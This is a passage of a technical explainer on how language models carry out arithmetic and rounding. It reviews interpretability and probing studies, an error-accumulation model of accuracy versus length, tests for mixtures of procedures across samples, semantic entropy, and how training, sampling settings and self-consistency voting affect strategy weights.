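The true procedure may not be on the list of candidates. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the individual neurons that four models use for short calculations such as 226 − 68. They found many that each respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to features of one operand, such as whether it is even. Each has a small effect, and together they usually give the correct answer the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

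In a test of this idea, switching off all the neurons associated with one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on other problems. With no neurons switched off, the problems the models got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than the ones they got right, but those neurons' combined support for the correct answer was weaker.

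If this account is right, no row of the prediction table describes the internal computation. One-digit lookahead could still predict many of the errors, because several partial rules might together behave like it. The account is harder to test from outputs because it does not predict which sums the model will get wrong. To add it to the table, a tester would have to measure the neurons' combined effect on each answer.

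The evidence also comes from models that represent a number such as 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that Mistral, Gemma and other models that split numbers into single digits might work differently. Their objection applies most directly to Llama-3-8B, which appears in both studies.

### What evidence from inside the models adds

Baeumel and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a particular quantity from a model's internal activity. Just before Mistral and Gemma wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum, probes identified the sum's units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. They identified the tens digit considerably more often.

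This supports limited lookahead, but the units digit is not the same as the carry. For 7 + 5, a model could represent that the total is over ten without representing the 2. The low score is therefore consistent with the influence of the units digits in sets 3 and 5.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that a wrong answer does not always mean the model lacks the information. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from a later generation, on three-digit sums, half of which it got wrong. Their probes identified the correct first digit more than 90 per cent of the time. Even if the probes failed only on sums the model got wrong, they would still have found the right digit in about 80 per cent of those cases. Sun and colleagues caution that the probes may be refining partial, noisy information rather than reading a finished answer.

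Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to detect carries in three-digit sums. By about the 19th of the model's 32 layers, the probes were almost always right for the units, tens and hundreds. This fits Llama-3's near-perfect accuracy on the five carry sets.

Probes show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested for both presence and use in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. He compared a version trained on example responses with the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. At the end of the prompt, probes identified carries with an average accuracy of 71 to 74 per cent, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for always choosing the more common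 answer.

Dalton then tried to change the carries. Take 2342 + 1315 = 3657. If an intervention made the model act as though a carry had entered the tens column, the answer should become 3667, with every other digit unchanged. He tried three methods:

- **Steering:** He moved the model's internal state in the direction that the probes associated with the opposite carry. This had almost no more effect than moving it the same distance in random directions.
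- **Swapping a learned component:** He trained a method to find the part of the internal state that represented the carry, then exchanged that part between two problems. On 64 new pairs of problems, this produced the predicted answer 1.6 per cent of the time in the earlier version and 12.5 per cent in the final one.
- **Copying internal states:** He replaced the model's states at eight consecutive tokens with states from a problem with the opposite carry. On 64 controlled pairs, this never produced the full predicted answer.

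Olmo-3 may still use carries despite these failures. Dalton points out that the carry information may be spread over more tokens or layers, or stored in a form his methods could not isolate. Until someone can change a carry inside the model and get the predicted answer, we can't tell from the probes whether the model uses anything like the carrying procedure in the prediction table.

Dalton's accuracy results also show that a long chain of carries is not necessarily a good test. All the versions he tested scored at least 96.8 per cent on problems where a carry passed through every column, but only 65.6 to 73.8 per cent on problems with digits that suggested carries without producing a long chain. Long chains can be easy for one-digit lookahead. In 5678 + 6789, every column produces a carry from its own digits, so looking one digit ahead is enough to predict each carry. A model may also have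 memorised a long chain from its training data, which included one of Dalton's test problems, 9999 + 1.

A model that writes the digits of its answer in reverse order can work out each carry before it needs it, so it should not need lookahead. But the final version of Olmo-3 was 56.9 per cent accurate when writing answers backwards, compared with 85.9 per cent in the usual order. This drop does not refute the lookahead hypothesis, because the two conditions used different problems and writing a number backwards is an unfamiliar task. A fairer test would use the same problems in both orders and first check that the model can reverse a number it is given.

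## Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro changes its addition method with length

Most people know 7 + 5 by heart, add 38 and 47 in their heads and use paper for two ten-digit numbers. A language model may also use different procedures for short and long sums, which would make it a mixture of procedures whose weights depend on the input. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro may do this. They predicted how accuracy should fall with length if a model's procedure stays the same, and found that Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition did not follow the prediction. They did not compare its answers with those of any named algorithm.

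### A curve for one fixed procedure

The prediction starts from an imaginary network that does the task perfectly and a copy whose internal settings are slightly wrong. Each step requires attention to only a few digits, but the copy also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. These errors build up as the input gets longer. If the largest error during an answer crosses a threshold, the copy writes a wrong digit and the whole answer counts as wrong.

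The error has q components, or "error directions", which roughly correspond to the wrong tokens that might plausibly replace the right one. Each component follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ²c², where c is the length of the task. The answer is right if the squares of the components add up to less than a threshold τ². With a noise rate defined as r = qσ²/τ², the accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

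Here γ(s, y) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table shows its predictions for r = 0.0001. The last column instead assumes the same small chance of a slip on every digit, chosen to match the predicted accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent slips |
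|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Accumulating errors reduce accuracy only a little on short tasks, but accuracy falls steeply as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula that assumes independent errors did not fit their data well.

The values of r and q can differ between models and prompts, but they must stay the same at every length because we assume the model uses a single procedure. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) lists "digit-scaling consistency" among three properties that any system genuinely following the addition algorithm must have.

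A good fit is only weak evidence for the rest of the theory. The variance grows with c² if the errors reinforce one another, but only with c if they are unrelated. Both versions fitted the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli chose c² because it gave smaller values of q, which were easier to interpret as numbers of error directions.

### Where the curve failed

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could reason before answering, on eight tasks:

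- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number and adding another
- choosing list entries with the largest sum, without taking two neighbours
- moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- adding decimal numbers with a plain prompt
- adding decimal numbers with a prescribed algorithm
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying a number by 7869.

The experiments used about 200,000 distinct prompts, usually 200 for each length and model. With 200 prompts, a measured accuracy of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

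The formula fitted in nearly every case, with some smaller deviations. On plain addition, it fitted Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Pro. Raju and Netrapalli describe Pro's errors as erratic and suggest that Pro may use different algorithms for different lengths.

To check this, they wrote a second prompt that imposed an algorithm. To combine 123 and 4567, for example, the model had to:

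1. Split the numbers into digits and reverse them, giving 3, 2, 1 and 7, 6, 5, 4.
2. Pair the digits, using 0 where the shorter number runs out, and add each pair, giving 10, 8, 6 and 4.
3. Carry the tens, giving 0, 9, 6 and 4.
4. Reverse the digits and join them, giving 4690.

The prompt used the word "manipulate" instead of "addition" for the operation on the two numbers, to discourage the model from using methods learned in training. One step still used the word "add" for the digits in each pair. With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models, including Pro.

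The paper discloses that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which develops both Gemini models, and that a Google Cloud award to Raju's institute supported the experiments.

### Whether a poor fit shows a change of algorithm

A change of algorithm could worsen the formula's fit. Suppose a model uses a method with r = 0.0004 for numbers of up to 60 digits and one with r = 0.0001 for longer numbers, with q = 2 for both. Its accuracy would fall to 52 per cent at 58 digits and then rise to 93 per cent at 62. No single pair of values for r and q can produce a rise, because the formula always predicts lower accuracy for longer tasks.

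The results on other tasks also give the idea some support. Pro followed the formula on binary addition, where the prompt was just as plain and prescribed no steps, so plain wording alone is unlikely to explain the failure. However, the fitted values imply that Pro's accuracy on binary addition fell to one half at about 15 digits, so this comparison provides little evidence about longer numbers.

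Accuracy can also depart from a smooth curve without any change of algorithm. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits, so other lengths leave one or two digits over. The way a model splits numbers can therefore make accuracy rise and fall with length, but this cannot explain Pro's results because Gemini 2.5 appears to read digits one at a time.

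Bie and colleagues, who also work at Google, classed 92.4 per cent of Pro's errors as either misalignments or close carry errors. The misalignments were usually by one digit. For example, adding 555,555 and 123,456 as if the first number had an extra zero gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Ordinary column addition with occasional mistakes could produce both types of error. If the risk of misalignment varied irregularly with length, accuracy would too, even if the procedure stayed the same.

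The imposed algorithm makes misalignment less likely because the model has to write out each pair of digits. We would therefore expect the fit to improve whether Pro had been switching algorithms or had been using one algorithm and misaligning the numbers. Bie and colleagues do not discuss Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, and their results do not rule it out.

A good fit also does not show that a model uses only one procedure. If two methods are equally accurate at every length, a model can switch between them without changing the curve. Flash and DeepSeek R1 could be doing this on plain addition.

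### What else the imposed prompt changed

The second prompt imposed an algorithm, but it also changed the wording, separated the numbers with a comma instead of a plus sign, and required the model to write out its intermediate results. Any of these other changes could have affected accuracy.

The results for Flash and DeepSeek R1 help to show how much the new prompt changed. Neither needed an imposed algorithm to follow the formula, yet both did much better with one. The accuracies below come from putting the fitted values of r and q into the formula for 20-digit numbers:

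| Model | q, plain prompt | q, imposed algorithm | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, imposed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.54 | 3.5 | 50% | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.33 | 3.1 | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 0.56 | Formula failed | 75% |

Raju and Netrapalli argue that labelling each digit with its place helps a model attend to the right digits, which could explain such gains. When they had Flash write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labels every digit this way, its fitted accuracy fell to one half at about 17 digits instead of 8. With the standard prompt, Pro reached that point at about 12. The addition prompt's lists and pairs may help in a similar way, whether or not they stop a model from switching algorithms.

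Accuracy can also depend more on the written reasoning than on which model completes it. Dalton took reasoning that three versions of Olmo-3 had written for addition problems and had the other versions complete it. Accuracy was similar whichever version completed a given piece of reasoning, but all three were more accurate with reasoning from the final version.

Pro's q is hard to interpret even with the imposed algorithm, because 0.56 makes little sense as a count of error directions. Raju and Netrapalli point out that q can also reflect differences in size between directions, but even one dominant direction would give a value of about 1. Across all the tasks and models, only Pro's two results on decimal addition are below 1.

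A low q means that accuracy declines gradually. On long sums, doubling the length divides the predicted accuracy by about 2 to the power q, a factor of 11 for Flash and 1.5 for Pro with the imposed algorithm. Pro's gradual decline could arise if it handled some sums of the same length much more reliably than others, because averaging over easy and hard sums makes accuracy fall more slowly with length. The imposed algorithm may therefore have left some of this variation in place. Raju and Netrapalli scored only the final sum, so their accuracy figures cannot show whether Pro followed each step.

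A smaller problem is that the plain prompt's worked example contained a typo in early experiments with Flash and Pro, and the graphs combine those results with later ones from the corrected prompt. Raju and Netrapalli report that accuracy was similar with and without the typo. The formula also fitted Flash's combined results, so the typo probably does not explain Pro's failure. The published data mark the affected prompts, so others can check.

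### A direct test

A direct test needs discriminating inputs of equal length. Raju and Netrapalli don't name the algorithms that Pro might be using, so a tester would have to propose some. One candidate is the one-digit lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues. Another, invented here for illustration, adds the digits in blocks of three and forgets any carry between blocks:

| Candidate procedure | 231,246 + 412,155 | 231,672 + 412,755 |
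|---|---|---|
| Full carrying | 643,401 | 644,427 |
| One-digit lookahead, random choice at 9 | 643,401 or 643,301 | 644,427 |
| Blocks of three, forgetting carries between them | 643,401 | 643,427 |

Both sums have six digits and two carries. In the first, the tens digits add up to 9, so lookahead has to guess the carry. In the second, a carry passes from one block to the next, so the block method's answer is 1,000 too low.

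The tester would build many problems of both types at each of several lengths, such as 20, 40 and 60 digits, and give them to Pro with and without the imposed algorithm. If Pro switched from lookahead to blocks as the numbers got longer, its errors with the plain prompt would move from the first type of problem to the second. This shift should disappear with the imposed algorithm. If Pro used one error-prone method throughout, its errors would become more common with length but stay in the same kinds of column. Misaligned answers would be a separate group, because shifting one number changes most of the answer's digits.

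Other prompts should change one feature at a time. One could use the imposed prompt's wording without its steps, another could ask for written working without specifying a method, and a third could impose a different algorithm. If switching caused the poor fit, any algorithm that Pro followed consistently should produce a regular curve, though different algorithms may produce different curves.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) applied this approach to a counting task, changing the answer format and examining the wrong answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong answers on large counts were exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 cases. The same error accounted for 31 of 62 wrong answers when the model wrote the number in words and 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. The error therefore did not come from how the model wrote the final answer, although it could still have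 been a slip in the reasoning.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated Raju and Netrapalli's addition experiment on newer models. Their conference slides cover only the original three. Their entire study cost about $11,000 in computing, so repeating the addition tests should cost much less. If their published data include the models' answers, someone could, as a first check, sort Pro's wrong sums by type and see whether the proportions change with length, without running new prompts. But to find out whether Pro always uses the same method on a particular sum, a tester would have to ask it that sum many times.

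## Reading variation across samples as a mixture of procedures

Suppose a tester asks a model to round 2.5 to a whole number a hundred times, in the same words each time, and gets 3 in 60 responses and 2 in the other 40. The model may be rounding half up in some samples and following another rule in the rest, as in the mixture formula

p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) pₖ(y | x), where wₖ(x) is the mixing weight of procedure k.

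Answers to one prompt can vary for three reasons:

- The model switches between procedures.
- There is noise within a single procedure, such as a slip or a coin toss at exact halves.
- The prompt has more than one reading. "Round −2.5 up to a whole number" could mean towards larger numbers, which gives −2, or away from zero, which gives −3.

A tester can check whether a prompt is ambiguous by rewording it. If the prompt asks for "the next whole number above −2.5", only −2 fits, so any variation that came from the word "up" should disappear. A plain request to round 2.5 doesn't specify what to do with a half, so choosing half-up over half-to-even could count as choosing a procedure or as interpreting the request. Addition is a less ambiguous test, because 246 + 155 has only one right answer.

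### What semantic entropy leaves open

The best-known interpretation of variation between samples is that it is a sign of uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) wanted to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C in one sample and incorrectly KRAS G12D in the next.

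They drew ten answers to each question and had a language model group those that imply one another, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups c:

SE(x) = Σ_c P(c | x) log(1/P(c | x)).

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 69 per cent for entropy over the exact wording, and would be 50 per cent by chance.

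The 60/40 split on 2.5 has an entropy of 0.971 bits. In a mixture, noise within the procedures contributes Σₖ wₖ H(answers if k) of that total, and switching between procedures contributes the rest. The noise term is the same kind of term that a tester subtracts to correct expected information gain for slips.

If the model alternates between two deterministic rules, all 0.971 bits come from switching. If it uses one rule that settles exact halves by a weighted coin toss, all 0.971 bits are noise. Semantic entropy is the same in both cases.

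Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not separate uncertainty in the underlying data from uncertainty due to limited information. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), which estimates semantic entropy more efficiently, doesn't separate them either. Separating them still wouldn't identify the procedures, because training texts that disagree about how to round 2.5 could produce a model that switches between rules or one that picks an answer at random.

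Low semantic entropy does not show that a model is right. A model that turned 2.8 into 2 every time would have zero semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address systematic reasoning errors.

The score also depends on how the answers are grouped. In one example, a model was asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as arbitrary. To test for procedures, it makes more sense to have one group for each answer in the prediction table and one for everything else.

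### The signature of a mixture

The tests from here to the sample-size table are derivations from the mixture formula, not published experiments. If slips are rare and the weights depend on the type of input, a mixture should produce:

- almost no variation on agreement inputs
- variation on discriminating inputs, with nearly all answers among those the candidates predict
- roughly the same weights on all inputs of one type, such as halves with an even whole part.

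Here is what three explanations of the 60/40 split predict for other numbers:

| Explanation | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-up in 60% of samples, half-to-even in 40% | 2 | 3 (60%) or 2 (40%) | 4 | 5 (60%) or 4 (40%) |
| One procedure that rounds each exact half up with 60% probability | 2 | 3 (60%) or 2 (40%) | 4 (60%) or 3 (40%) | 5 (60%) or 4 (40%) |
| Half-up, slipping to the other neighbour 40% of the time | 2 (60%) or 3 (40%) | 3 (60%) or 2 (40%) | 4 (60%) or 3 (40%) | 5 (60%) or 4 (40%) |

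All three explanations predict the same answers for 2.5, so more samples of 2.5 won't distinguish them. The input 3.5 separates the mixture from the other two, and 2.3 separates the coin toss from frequent slips.

A mixture hypothesis is too flexible unless its weights are stable across inputs. If every number can have its own weights, a mixture of half-up and half-to-even can fit any split between 2 and 3 at 2.5 and any split between 4 and 5 at 4.5. The tester should therefore estimate the weights on some numbers ending in .5 and use them to predict the results on others. Even with stable weights, sampling error will cause small differences. With 100 samples each of 2.5 and 4.5 and a true split of 60/40, the two measured shares could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points.

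### Two numbers in one response

Testing 3.5 separately can distinguish a mixture of half-up and half-to-even from a weighted coin, because both rules round 3.5 to 4. It doesn't work for half-up and truncation, which give 4 and 3. A 60/40 mixture of these two rules splits 60/40 on 3.5, as the weighted coin would. The tester could use 2.8 instead, because truncation gives 2 and the coin-tossing procedure gives 3.

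Half-up and half-down rounding differ only on exact halves, so a 60/40 mixture of them gives the same distribution of answers as the weighted coin on every number. Testing a single number therefore can't distinguish the mixture from the coin.

The solution is to look at combinations of answers, as latent class analysis does with children, by asking for 2.5 and 3.5 as two separate answers in one response. A model that uses one procedure throughout each response will give matching answers, while independent coin tosses will often give mismatched ones:

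| Answers to 2.5 and 3.5 | Half-up in 60% of responses, truncation in 40% | Independent 60/40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 60% | 36% |
| 2 and 3 | 40% | 16% |
| 3 and 3 | 0% | 24% |
| 2 and 4 | 0% | 24% |

Independent choices produce a mismatched pair in 48 per cent of responses, so the chance of seeing none in ten responses is about one in 700. A mixture with errors in 5 per cent of roundings also produces mismatched pairs, but only in about 9.5 per cent of responses.

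Other rounding rules also predict the mismatched pairs. Half-to-even gives 2 and 4, and half-to-odd gives 3 and 3, so a mixture of four rules could imitate independent choices. Asking for 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 together makes this confusion much less likely, because the four rules produce only four of the 16 possible patterns, while independent 60/40 choices would produce one of the other 12 in 73 per cent of responses.

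Altabaa and Lafferty note that classical results on identifying a mixture often rely on restricting its components or on having several views of the same draw. A prediction table restricts the components, and a paired question provides a second view.

### When the first answer influences the second

Matching answers don't prove that the model chose a rule before it began answering. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, two samples of one prompt differ only in the tokens drawn. If the model answers without written reasoning, the first answer is the first place where half-up and truncation can differ, so the second answer can match it only by depending on it. The model might be continuing with a rule, or it might be rounding the second number in the same direction as the first.

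Several controls help to separate these possibilities:

- Ask about 3.5 first. A mixture with stable weights predicts the same pairs in the same proportions.
- Ask about 2.5 alone. If the share of 3s differs from the share in the paired test, asking for two answers has changed the weights.
- Replace 3.5 with 3.8. After turning 2.5 into 2, a truncating model should answer 3, while one that only sends halves downward should answer 4.
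- Supply the first answer yourself. If the model wrote reasoning before answering, keep the reasoning but change the first answer, then see which of them the second answer follows.

Earlier answers can also make later ones differ more. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025), solutions that a model wrote in a list or one after another were more varied than independent samples. The aim there was variety, so the effect may be weaker in a rounding test, but the tester can't assume that any influence between answers favours consistency.

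### How many samples to draw

A procedure with weight w appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ. To make that probability at least 95 per cent, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − w).

| Weight of the procedure | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

With only ten samples, the tester would miss a 10 per cent procedure about 35 per cent of the time.

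Seeing a procedure's answer once isn't enough to identify the procedure. A half-up model that slips on 5 per cent of roundings has a 77 per cent chance of rounding 2.5 to 2 at least once in 29 responses. Paired questions are more reliable, because the model would have to slip twice in one response to give truncation's answers, 2 and 3. The chance of this in at least one of 29 responses is about 7 per cent.

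### Strategies with the same final answer

All these tests fail if the procedures always give the same final answer. A model can solve 348 + 274 by carrying from the right or by adding 500, 110 and 12. Both methods give 622, so the final answers have zero entropy however often the model switches between them, and any evidence of switching has to come from the written steps.

Altabaa and Lafferty built a benchmark of this kind, with three known strategies for each of six tasks:

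| Task | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Add four single-digit numbers | Left to right; right to left; in pairs |
| Sort five single-digit numbers | Bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Find a shortest path on a 6 × 6 grid | Right first; down first; alternating |
| Solve ax + b = c | Subtract, then divide; divide, then subtract; inverse operations |
| Convert a number up to 255 to base 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Repeated division; via binary; decomposition into powers |
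| Add two three-digit numbers | Carry from right to left; partial sums from left to right; rounding decomposition |

They trained language models on worked solutions that used the strategies equally often. The main comparison used two pretrained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They then froze the trained models and tried to recover the strategies from sampled solutions without the strategy labels. A parser could identify the strategy in each solution, so they could check the result afterwards.

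The method splits the frozen model's behaviour into two parts. A *router* takes the problem as input and produces a probability distribution over a hidden variable z. A *generator* writes the solution, given the problem and a value of z. The router corresponds to the weights wₖ(x) and the generator to pₖ(y | x), except that z is a list of continuous numbers instead of a label. During training only, another network infers a value of z from the finished solution.

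Standard variational training, a common way to fit models with hidden variables, minimises

E[−log g(y | x, z)] + β KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ r(z | x)), with β = 1.

Here g is the generator, r is the router and q is the network that takes the solution as input. The first term measures how badly the generator predicts the solution. The second, a KL divergence, measures how far q's distribution over z is from the router's.

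The 60/40 rounding example shows why this can leave z unused. A generator that ignores z has an average prediction loss of 0.971 bits and a KL term of zero. If z instead encodes which rule to use, the prediction loss falls to zero but the KL term rises to 0.971 bits, so the total is the same. Training starts from a copy of the frozen model, which already gives the right distribution of answers without z, so learning to use z would not lower the total loss. In Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments, standard training kept the solutions valid but did not align z with the strategies.

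Lowering β reduces the penalty for using z. At β = 0.1, the two totals in the rounding example become 0.971 and 0.097. But the model can then reduce the loss by using z to record anything about the solution, including its length or formatting. Standard training from random weights gave weak results at β = 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

### Looking where the solution branches

Altabaa and Lafferty's solution was to put more weight on tokens that the frozen model finds hard to predict. The *surprisal* of a token is

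bₜ = −log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens).

Surprisal is high where several continuations are plausible, often where the choice of token determines the model's strategy. The main variants weight each token in proportion to a power of its surprisal, and some mix in a uniform weight so that low-surprisal tokens still count. They also divide the prediction term by the frozen model's average loss, so that it measures the fraction of the loss that remains when the generator is given z.

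For example, suppose a solution has 40 tokens and the first one reveals which of three equally likely strategies the model is using. That token's average surprisal is 1.585 bits. If each of the other 39 tokens has a surprisal of 0.01 bits, weighting by surprisal gives the first token about 80 per cent of the total weight, compared with 2.5 per cent under uniform weighting.

Altabaa and Lafferty scored the results in two ways. *Distributional fidelity* is the share of generated solutions that are valid and follow a known strategy. *Strategy alignment* is the probability that one value of z produces the same strategy on two problems of the same kind. The surprisal-weighted objective recovered strategy-aligned values of z while keeping fidelity high, whereas standard training achieved only high fidelity. When they reversed the weighting to emphasise predictable tokens, alignment weakened, which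 supports their explanation.

However, neither score measures whether the mixing weights were preserved. A generator that always used bubble sort would score perfectly on both for sorting problems. Such a collapse is unlikely, because the generator had to reproduce solutions with all three strategies, and values of z inferred from different strategies formed separate groups. Comparing each strategy's share before and after would show whether the weights changed.

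The method also had partial failures. When Altabaa and Lafferty used surprisal weights alone, predictions of the remaining tokens seemed to get worse. The meaning of z depended on the task, so the same region could stand for merge sort in one task and repeated division in another. Their theoretical analysis implies that, if nothing favours simple descriptions, a formatting habit can displace the strategy whenever the habit reveals more about the solution.

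They caution that the tasks are synthetic and that the method may not extend to open-ended reasoning. The method also requires access to the model's weights. If a tester already has a parser, counting the strategies in sampled solutions is much easier. The router and generator would be most useful where nobody knows which strategies to look for, but someone would still have to work out what each region of z means.

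### Counting approaches to one problem

Researchers have used a language model to sort solutions to ordinary mathematics problems by approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as distinct if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint, such as coordinate rather than synthetic geometry.

To check whether people could apply this definition, they collected two independent human judgements on each of 80 pairs of solutions. The two judgements agreed for 64 pairs (80 per cent). GPT-5.2, which did the sorting, matched the final human labels for 85 per cent of the 80 pairs, and for all but two of the 64.

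Differences in wording were a poor measure of differences in approach, because simple rewording could make two solutions with the same approach look further apart than two with different approaches. A tester who measured only how much the text varied could therefore mistake one procedure for several.

The number of procedures also depends on how finely the judge divides them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes a judging prompt under which two solutions with the same general approach still count as different if their crucial intermediate steps differ. Mixing weights therefore mean little unless the tester states which differences make two procedures distinct.

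Lee and colleagues used their method to measure the effect of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers. They counted the distinct approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions to the same problem, averaged over 150 problems, and measured accuracy on a separate test:

| Model | Approaches before | Approaches after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
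| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.302 | 1.786 | 15.19% | 27.81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.956 | 1.761 | 19.10% | 37.08% |

The number of approaches can drop only slightly when their weights change a lot, so the weights would be more informative than the count. If a model uses two approaches equally often, 16 solutions will almost always include both. If the split shifts to 90/10, the expected number of approaches is still 1.81.

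A judge is less trustworthy if the model was rewarded in training for satisfying it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that one judge classed as different. The number of approaches fell by 18 per cent according to that judge, but by 38 per cent according to a separate judge not used in training.

### How training and sampling settings change the weights

Reinforcement learning can concentrate the mixture weights on one strategy even when several work equally well. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified case with several equally good strategies and one bad one. If training happens to reinforce one good strategy first, its probability rises at the expense of the others until it takes over. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this, but the final mixture can't be more diverse than the original.

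*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models whose original training combined several data sets. Reinforcement learning quickly led them to write solutions in just one data set's format, although a stronger penalty preserved some solutions in another format. Format isn't the same as procedure, so this is only indirect evidence about strategies.

Training can also change the list of candidate procedures. In the controlled experiments of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning combined simpler steps they could already perform into new strategies, rather than just giving more weight to complete strategies they already had. A prediction table made for an early version of a model may therefore lack a procedure that a later version uses.

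The size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 by the variety of meaning in 16 outputs per prompt. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of the original model's variety on average, while the two fully trained versions kept 38 and 34 per cent. This is compatible with the fall in the number of approaches after GRPO, because the comparison used text similarity, which Lee and colleagues found unreliable for detecting approaches. The comparison also left out the written reasoning of the models trained to reason before answering.

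Sampling settings change the mixture weights without any training. When two procedures diverge at a single token, lowering the temperature makes the more common one even more frequent.

A procedure with a weight of 10 per cent at a temperature of 1 falls to about 2.5 per cent at 0.6, the temperature Karouzos and colleagues used. Its chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples drops from 81 to 33 per cent. Raising the temperature makes rare procedures appear more often, but it also makes slips more common. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues that raising the temperature cannot recover strategies whose probability vanished during training. Even at a temperature of 2, a procedure with a weight of one in a million would rise to only one in a thousand.

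Another common setting, *nucleus sampling*, can remove a procedure from the samples. It keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level and discards the rest. With the level at 0.9, as in the semantic entropy experiments, if the token that starts the main procedure has a probability of 92 per cent, it would be the only one left. Procedures that start with other tokens would never appear, however many samples the tester drew. To estimate the model's own probability of using each procedure, the tester should sample at a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling and similar cut-offs switched off.

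## How self-consistency voting hides a mixture

To find out which procedures a model uses, a tester needs every sample. People who only want the right answer often draw many samples too, but keep just the most common final answer. This is *self-consistency voting*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It works in three steps:

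1. Prompt the model to reason in writing before it answers.
2. Sample several responses to the same prompt.
3. Discard the reasoning, count the final answers and return the most frequent one.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5 per cent with a single response in which it always took the most likely token. Voting over 40 sampled responses raised its score to 74.4 per cent. Voting also raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1 to 78.0 per cent, but that of the much smaller UL2-20B only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent.

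Those gains were measured on models from 2022. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that 20 samples improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 models on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA by only 0.4 per cent.

### What the vote throws away

Wang and colleagues describe the method as "marginalizing out" the reasoning, which means adding up the probabilities of all the reasoning paths r that lead to the same answer a:

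p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r, a | x).

If we group the paths by procedure, this sum is the mixture formula applied to final answers. It keeps the total for each answer but not which procedures contributed to it. The vote then estimates which answer has the largest total and discards the totals as well.

The second loss is often more serious, because a tester can compare the answer distributions on 2.5, 3.5 and other discriminating inputs without the reasoning, but not without the counts.

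*PETS*, a 2026 paper on how to divide samples among questions, states the usual assumption behind voting, that the sampled answers reflect the model's "internal true answer". A model that switches between procedures may not have such an answer. The three examples below show how voting affects the results from such a model. They follow from the mixture formula and are not published experiments.

### A split that disappears

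Suppose a model rounds 2.5 to 3 in 60 per cent of samples and to 2 in the rest. The table shows what happens when a service votes over an odd number of samples, which avoids ties:

| Samples per vote | Vote returns 3 | Two separate votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 43% |
| 15 | 79% | 34% |
| 41 | 90% | 17% |
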